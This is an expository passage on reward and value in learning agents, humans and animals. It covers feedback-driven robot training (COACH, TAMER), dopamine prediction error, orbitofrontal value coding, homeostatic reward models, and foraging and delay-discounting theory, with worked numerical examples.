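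Suppose a trainer gives a dog +6 when its behaviour improves from bad to alright, −3 when it relapses, and 0 once good behaviour is routine. A dog that keeps improving and relapsing gains 3 per cycle, while a reliably good dog gains nothing. MacGlashan et al. cite earlier studies in which treating feedback as reward led learners into similar positive-reward loops.

Their program, COACH, makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, without trying to collect as much praise as possible. They show that if the feedback equals the advantage, COACH settles on a policy that no small change can improve. In a demonstration on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. An older program, TAMER, learned only the three simpler ones.

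TAMER treats feedback as an example of how good an action is in a given situation. After a burst of rewards had taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, a single further reward for staying made it move, because that reward was much less than the earlier total and TAMER lowered its estimate for staying. One of the researchers did all the training, so the demonstration shows that COACH can work but gives little evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

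*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to neural networks. It describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the policy the trainer wants. This different comparison wouldn't explain the dog experiment on its own, because the desired route was the same in all three groups.

### One set of sounds, four questions

Results from choices, reports and feedback can disagree because people are answering different questions. Ariely and Loewenstein tested this for duration by keeping the experiences the same and changing only the question. They used 27 high-pitched sounds lasting 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some stayed at one volume, and others became louder or softer. Undergraduates at Duke University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part in four experiments:

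| | Each sound by itself | Each sound against a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How annoying was it? | How annoying was it compared with the standard? |
| Decision | How much would we have to pay you to hear it again? | Would you rather hear it again or hear the standard? |

Participants paid more attention to duration when they made decisions or comparisons. The difference was largest between rating each sound by itself, the usual method in earlier studies of duration neglect, and choosing between a sound and the standard. Ratings alone would therefore have misrepresented how much participants minded a longer noise.

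People can take duration into account without adding up moments. If they were adding, ten more seconds of a loud noise would worsen their rating more than ten more seconds of a quiet one. Charles Schreiber and Kahneman found in 2000 that people judged longer noises to be worse, but that the effect of extra time didn't depend on how loud the noise was. An experiment that tests for a sum therefore has to vary both duration and intensity.

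The students in the cold-water experiment chose between two trials from memory, so we can't use their choices to separate what they felt from what they recalled. We can use their dial readings to do this, because they gave them during the trials. When a trainer gives feedback with a slider, the same position can mean praise for a small improvement or disappointment with a good performance. To infer her goal from the feedback, we also have to measure what behaviour she expected.

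## Experiments and field observations on animals and nerve cells

Animals can't rate their discomfort, so researchers infer what something is worth to an animal from its choices, its effort and the firing of its nerve cells. The best-known recordings of nerve cells come from midbrain cells that release dopamine, the chemical messenger that Berridge's rats lacked.

### Dopamine and prediction error

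Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey earned a little fruit juice by touching a lever. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the time the juice would have come.

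Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained all three results with a formula from reinforcement learning:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the discounted sum of rewards that the animal predicts from then on. The prediction error δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so V is 0 until it does.

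| Trial | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The juice has a reward of 1 whenever it arrives, but the neurons respond to it in the first trial and not in the second, so their firing doesn't measure the juice's immediate worth. In the model, that worth is r(t), which the neurons have to receive from elsewhere in the brain. The prediction error depends on history because predictions come from experience, even though the reward in the formula is Markov. People training the virtual dog gave similar feedback, since their response to a step depended on the dog's earlier behavior.

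Schultz and colleagues also assume that future cues and rewards depend only on the present cues. Under that assumption, a brief light can predict juice a second later only if something records how long ago the light came on. They therefore add to the state a separate signal for each time step since the light, and acknowledge that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps such a record.

In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues tested whether the error causes learning, which recordings alone can't show. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The formula explains this because the light already predicts the food, so the error is zero. When the researchers artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons as the predicted reward arrived, the rats did learn about the added cue.

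A single error signal leaves out much of what an animal needs to know about rewards. The neurons responded alike to apple and juice, and mostly didn't respond to a puff of air on the hand. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal that couldn't tell which stimulus had caused a burst might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Even in their original proposal, they thought that realistic behaviour also required signals about the kind of reward.

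### Marginal utility in two monkeys

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, asked whether dopamine neurons respond to the amount of juice or to its worth to the monkey. They measured utility from choices between gambles, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. The researchers then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in further gambles to fill in the rest of the utility curve.

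For both monkeys, utility rose slowly for small amounts of juice, steeply for medium amounts and slowly again for large amounts. The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles without having to choose. In each gamble, the better outcome was 0.15 ml above the average.

| Even chance of | Slope of the utility curve | Response to the better outcome |
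|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The responses are increases over resting activity, in standardised units. The same extra 0.15 ml of juice produced about twice the response where it added most to utility. In a second test, the monkeys received up to 12 different amounts of juice at unpredictable moments. The responses of another 37 neurons rose with the utility curve, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in the two monkeys.

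The evidence is weaker for disappointments, because the response to the worse outcomes showed no significant relation to utility across the neurons as a whole. As *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out, a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so a neuron with a low resting rate has little room to signal how disappointing an outcome is. The experiment used only two monkeys and equally likely outcomes, and Stauffer and colleagues don't claim to have found where the utilities originate.

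The monkeys' choices didn't depend detectably on the previous outcome or on how much juice they had already drunk that day. A person with a square-root utility for her total earnings takes more risks as the total grows, but the monkeys showed no detectable change of this kind, so they seem to have valued each drink separately. A Markov reward based on the size of the drink would fit this, although the effect of the day's total came fairly close to statistical significance in one monkey (p = 0.09).

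According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, dopamine neurons also respond more strongly to more probable rewards and less strongly to later or more bitter ones, and their responses follow a monkey's preferences between different kinds of reward. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* concludes that the dopamine signal is a prediction error in units of subjective value.

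### Do all dopamine neurons carry the same number?

The entry on reinforcement learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes dopamine signals as less uniform than researchers once thought and questions whether animals learn from a single value.

Will Dabney and his colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be to raise their firing. They proposed that some neurons use optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones, so that together they represent a range of possible outcomes. Such a group of neurons could distinguish an even chance of 2 or 10 drops from a guaranteed 6 drops, although the average is the same. This challenges the idea that the brain stores only an average value, but the reward for each drop could still be a single number.

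In 2025, Paul Masset and his colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice also discount the future at different rates, so no single γ describes them all. An agent that combined several rates might need to keep track of time, as with the two villages that had different discount factors. The same year, Francesca Greenstreet and her colleagues reported that the dopamine signal in one part of the mouse striatum, a region that receives dopamine, reflected how unexpected a movement was, regardless of the reward it brought. Such a signal could strengthen a habit without measuring worth.

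### A common neural currency

In economic models, an animal compares unlike goods on one scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains why neuroscientists were excited to find brain activity that seemed to match such a scale. Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes.

In the standard experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices. If it chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple to the monkey, and a cell that represents value on a common scale should fire equally for either. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of cells in this region of the monkey brain. Firing in the first group varies with the value of a particular juice on offer, in the second with which juice the monkey chooses, and in the third with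 the value of the chosen juice.

Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed human brain scans in 2012 and proposed that a nearby region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, represents very different rewards in a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* summarises the evidence for such a currency, though it questions whether one exists. Activity in these regions follows the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes, and in one study it tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces.

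A scan measures the combined activity of many cells, however, so it might not distinguish two rewards that activate different cells in the same place. It could also miss a value signal. In recordings by Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis, some prefrontal neurons fired more for a more valuable choice and others fired less, so averaging them cancelled the signal. The same researchers found that orbitofrontal neurons responded to the value of a choice relative to the values of recent choices. A reward of 5 would then produce a different response after a run of 2s than after a run of 8s, so we can't determine the reward's immediate worth from one cell's firing rate without also knowing that history.

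Many neurons fire in proportion to value, but Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that this doesn't show that the brain calculates values and compares them. An animal could instead learn directly what to do, by strengthening choices that have turned out well. Neurons that reflected how strongly the animal tends to make each choice would still fire more for the options it usually prefers. Such an animal would still need some signal that an outcome was good, even though it stored no values.

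Experiments that interfere with the region have not settled the question, because their results conflict. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose as before after researchers switched off the middle part of the region. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak electrical stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparisons between juices. The studies used different species and methods, so they could both be right. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other brain regions also represent subjective value, and that interfering with them affects decisions.

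Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) suggest in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?* that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task, such as which events lead to which outcomes. They point out that animals can manage without this region when they have experienced the values directly. On this view, value is one of several things the region helps to predict.

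### Food is worth more to a hungry animal

The same food can be worth more or less depending on an animal's hunger. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* cites experiments in which orbitofrontal neurons responded to an odour that signalled a particular juice, but responded less strongly after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then lowered the pellets' worth for some of them by making them ill after they ate pellets away from the lever. Back at the lever, these rats pressed less than rats that had not learned to associate the pellets with illness. The lever no longer delivered anything, so they could not have learned from pressing it that the pellets were worth less. They must have combined what they knew about what pressing produced with the pellets' new worth.

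Adams reported a year later that this effect depended on training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the illness, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The usual explanation is that longer training creates a habit, which relies on a value stored before the pellets lost their worth. It is unclear how general this effect of longer training is, since Sanne de Wit and her colleagues failed in five attempts to produce it in people.

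An animal may not immediately work less for food when it is full. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained while hungry to press a lever for food kept pressing when they were full, unless they had already eaten that food while full. They apparently had to learn how little the food was worth to them when full.

Birds and insects can also value an option according to how hungry they were when they learned about it. Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings in 2004 with two options that gave the same food. The birds learned about one option when they were hungry and the other after a meal. They later preferred the option they had learned about when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. Lorena Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer found the same preference in desert locusts in 2006.

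Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model shows why this preference need not be a problem for Markov rewards, even though both options give the same food to the same body at the moment of choice. The model rewards an action for bringing the body closer to its set point. In the general version, the reward is the fall in a drive that grows with the distance from the set point.

Suppose the drive is the square of that distance, and a meal adds 2 units of energy. If a starling gets the meal from one option when it is 6 units short, the reward is 36 − 16 = 20. If it gets the same meal from another option when it is 3 units short, the reward is 9 − 1 = 8. A bird that stores one value for each option, without recording how hungry it was, remembers 20 for the first and 8 for the second. When it is later 4 units short, the meal from either option has a reward of 16 − 4 = 12, but the bird chooses the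 first.

The reward is still Markov if the state includes the body's condition, but the bird's preference depends on history because its stored values leave that condition out. A bird that stored a separate value for each level of hunger would be indifferent between the options. This is only one possible explanation. Hunger might also make a bird learn faster or pay more attention.

We might expect an animal that maximises this reward to starve itself for the pleasure of eating. Discounting prevents that. If D₀ is the present drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later ones, the discounted sum of rewards is

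D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Maximising the discounted sum of rewards therefore means keeping future drives low. If an animal at its set point fasts until it is 3 units short, it receives a reward of −9, and eating its way back one step later earns +9. At γ = 0.9, the total is −9 + 8.1 = −0.9, so the fast isn't worthwhile. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the animal's first and last conditions, and hunger in between would make no difference. Keramati and Gutkin supported the model mainly by simulating experiments that others had already published. This shows that the model can fit known results, but it is a weaker test than making new predictions.

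### When to leave a patch

Ecologists more often measure what an animal gains per unit of time. In 1976, Eric Charnov asked how long an animal should stay in a patch of food that it is gradually using up. Under his marginal value theorem, it should leave when its rate of food gain falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time between patches.

Suppose a forager picks 10 berries in its first minute at a bush, then 6, 4, 3 and 2 in the following minutes, and all the bushes are alike.

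| Minutes at each bush | Berries from each bush | Berries per minute, 1 minute's travel | Berries per minute, 5 minutes' travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 16 | **5.33** | 2.29 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 23 | 4.60 | **2.56** |
| 5 | 25 | 4.17 | 2.50 |

If the next bush is one minute away, the forager should leave after two minutes, because the third minute would bring only 4 berries and the average is 5.33 per minute. If the next bush is five minutes away, it should stay for four minutes. The third minute brings 4 berries in both cases, but staying for them is worthwhile only when the next bush is five minutes away.

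Richard Cowie tested the theorem in 1977 with great tits in an aviary, where the birds searched for pieces of mealworm in pots of sawdust. When he made moving between pots slower by fitting tighter lids, the birds stayed longer at each pot. The theorem's predictions matched their behaviour better when he included the energy they used.

Kacelnik tested a similar prediction in 1984 with wild starlings feeding their young. He delivered mealworms to a tray at longer and longer intervals, and placed the tray between 8 and 600 metres from the nest. The birds collected more worms per trip when they had farther to fly, as the theorem predicts. He compared several measures of energy gain to see which fitted best, so the experiment supports rate maximisation in general more strongly than any particular measure of it.

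The theorem predicts the direction of a change better than the exact time of leaving. Peter Nonacs reviewed the experiments in 2001 and found that animals usually stayed in a patch longer than the theorem predicts. One possible reason is that leaving has disadvantages besides the time it takes, such as the danger of meeting a predator.

### Weighing food against danger

In 1986, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed comparing all behaviour by its effect on expected future reproduction, which they called the common currency. Unlike berries eaten per minute, this measure can be used to work out how much danger an animal should accept for a meal, and the answer depends on the animal's condition.

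Suppose a small bird has a 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent chance of surviving the night if it goes to roost with 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of energy. It can feed under cover, which adds 1 unit safely, or in the open, which adds 2 units but carries a 5 per cent chance that a hawk kills it.

| Energy in the afternoon | Survival if it feeds under cover | Survival if it feeds in the open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 0.95 × 80% = 76% |
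| 3 units | 95% | 0.95 × 99% = 94% |

The hungry bird should take the risk and the well-fed one shouldn't. A reward of 1 for being alive at dawn and 0 for everything else produces both choices without separate rewards for food and safety, as long as the state includes the bird's energy. Food then has no immediate reward, and all its worth comes from what it makes possible later.

In 1990, Thomas Caraco and his colleagues tested the prediction that an animal should gamble when a guaranteed meal is too small for it to survive. They let yellow-eyed juncos choose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds preferred the variable option at 1 °C, when they were losing energy, and the fixed one at 19 °C. But Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden concluded in 2013 that later experiments had given this prediction little consistent support.

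### What a wait costs

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, work out what any pursuit is worth to an animal that maximises its long-run rate of reward. If a pursuit brings a reward r and takes time t, its worth is

r − ρt,

where ρ is the animal's average rate of reward if it always accepts the pursuit. Suppose a pursuit brings 4 units in 4 seconds, and the animal spends 3 seconds between such opportunities and earns 0.7 units in that time. The average rate is 4.7/7, or 0.67 a second, so the pursuit is worth 4 − 4 × 0.67 = 1.31. An immediate gift of 1.31 in place of the pursuit would leave the average rate unchanged.

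If the animal instead earns 2.7 units in the 3 seconds between opportunities, the pursuit still brings 4 units in 4 seconds but is worth only 0.17, because the animal gives up more by waiting. If it earned more than 3 units in that time, the pursuit would have negative worth and the animal should refuse it.

In the original example, the full cost of time is 2.69, of which 0.93 is what the animal could have earned elsewhere. Sutlief and colleagues call the remaining 1.75 the apportionment cost. Waiting has this cost even when the animal can earn nothing elsewhere, because a longer pursuit takes up more of each round, so the animal completes fewer rounds and collects the pursuit's own reward less often.

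In reinforcement learning terms, the food is the reward and the worth of the pursuit is a value. We could also define a reward for each second as the food received minus ρ. That reward is Markov if ρ is fixed, but ρ depends on the whole environment and on the animal's policy. The animal can't find ρ by looking at its present surroundings, just as the robot couldn't see whether the stairwell door would lock.

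When the animal earns nothing between opportunities, the formula becomes r/(1 + t/T), where T is the time between them. This is the hyperbolic discounting that Ainslie described, with k equal to 1/T. Sutlief and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting and preference reversals aren't in themselves signs of irrationality.

Rate maximisation can explain why someone prefers the larger reward when both are distant and the smaller one when it is immediate, but not why she would change her mind during a single wait. The person described earlier, with k = 0.25 a month, preferred 60 in 13 months to 50 in 12, but took 50 immediately over 60 in a month. If she faces each choice repeatedly, with four months between rounds, both preferences maximise her average reward per month. With the long delays, waiting for the 60 gives an average of 60/17, or about 3.5 a month. After 12 months, waiting one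 more month would gain her another 10, far more than that average, so she should keep to her plan.

Sutlief and colleagues agree that real animals make mistakes. When animals can accept or refuse a single option, they do nearly as well as possible. When they must choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, they pick the smaller one too often. Sutlief and colleagues propose that animals judge reward rates correctly but give too little weight to the time they spend outside the option they are considering.

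Suppose the smaller reward is 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds, the larger is 5 units after 8.5 seconds, and the animal then spends 6 seconds earning nothing.

| Choice | Average rate with 6 seconds outside | Average rate if the animal treats 6 seconds as 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, sooner | 0.29 | **0.56** |
| Larger, later | **0.34** | 0.48 |

The larger reward is better, but the animal chooses the smaller one. If it could only accept or refuse each reward, it would choose correctly, because both bring more per second than the zero it earns outside. Sutlief and colleagues call this the malapportionment hypothesis. They selected it because it fits both patterns, but they present no new animal experiments. Its predictions still need testing, including that animals should discount more steeply than a perfect rate maximiser would.

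The hypothesis is about starting a pursuit, and it is not obvious how to extend it to leaving a patch. If travel counts as time outside the patch, giving it too little weight would make animals leave too early, but Nonacs found that they usually leave too late. If travel counts as part of pursuing the next patch, the hypothesis predicts that animals will leave too late. In 2019, Gary Kane and his colleagues found that rats both stayed too long and chose smaller, sooner rewards too often, which suggests that the two errors have a common cause.

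Lost opportunities during a wait may also explain why people often seem more patient than animals. A person answering a questionnaire about money to be received next year keeps earning and eating in the meantime, but a rat waiting for a pellet usually can't do anything else to get food. Sutlief and colleagues cite evidence that people discount much more steeply when they actually have to wait for a reward.

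### How much of behaviour does reward explain?

In January 2026, six researchers ended a series of debates on reinforcement learning by estimating how much of biological behaviour the standard theory explains. According to Sensorimotor AI's summary, Eli Sennesh and Fritz Sommer said 10 per cent, Adam Lowet and Anne Collins said roughly 10 to 20, and Niels Leadholm said 20. Tom Ringstrom, who, with Schrater, had argued that rewards make goals harder to combine, gave the highest estimate, 20 to 30 per cent.

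These figures are opinions rather than measurements, since there is no agreed way to count units of behaviour. Collins also pointed out that engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists mean different things by "reinforcement learning". Lowet, who was defending the theory, based his estimate partly on the size of the basal ganglia, the brain structures most closely linked to it. They make up about 1.5 per cent of the human brain, but volume is a poor guide to influence because a small structure can affect what the rest of the brain does.

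Sennesh objected more to using a reward with no physical meaning than to adding up rewards. If a reward function is only a number that is higher when behaviour is better, an experimenter doesn't know what to measure. He preferred quantities such as net energy gained per unit of time, though he admitted that they worked much like the value function he had proposed to abolish.

He also argued that the usual experiments leave out the hardest question, because a monkey that has learned to look left or right for juice has no opportunity to decide whether it should be pursuing juice. Lowet agreed that this was a problem but replied that nobody had yet devised an experiment that could test that decision in an animal.
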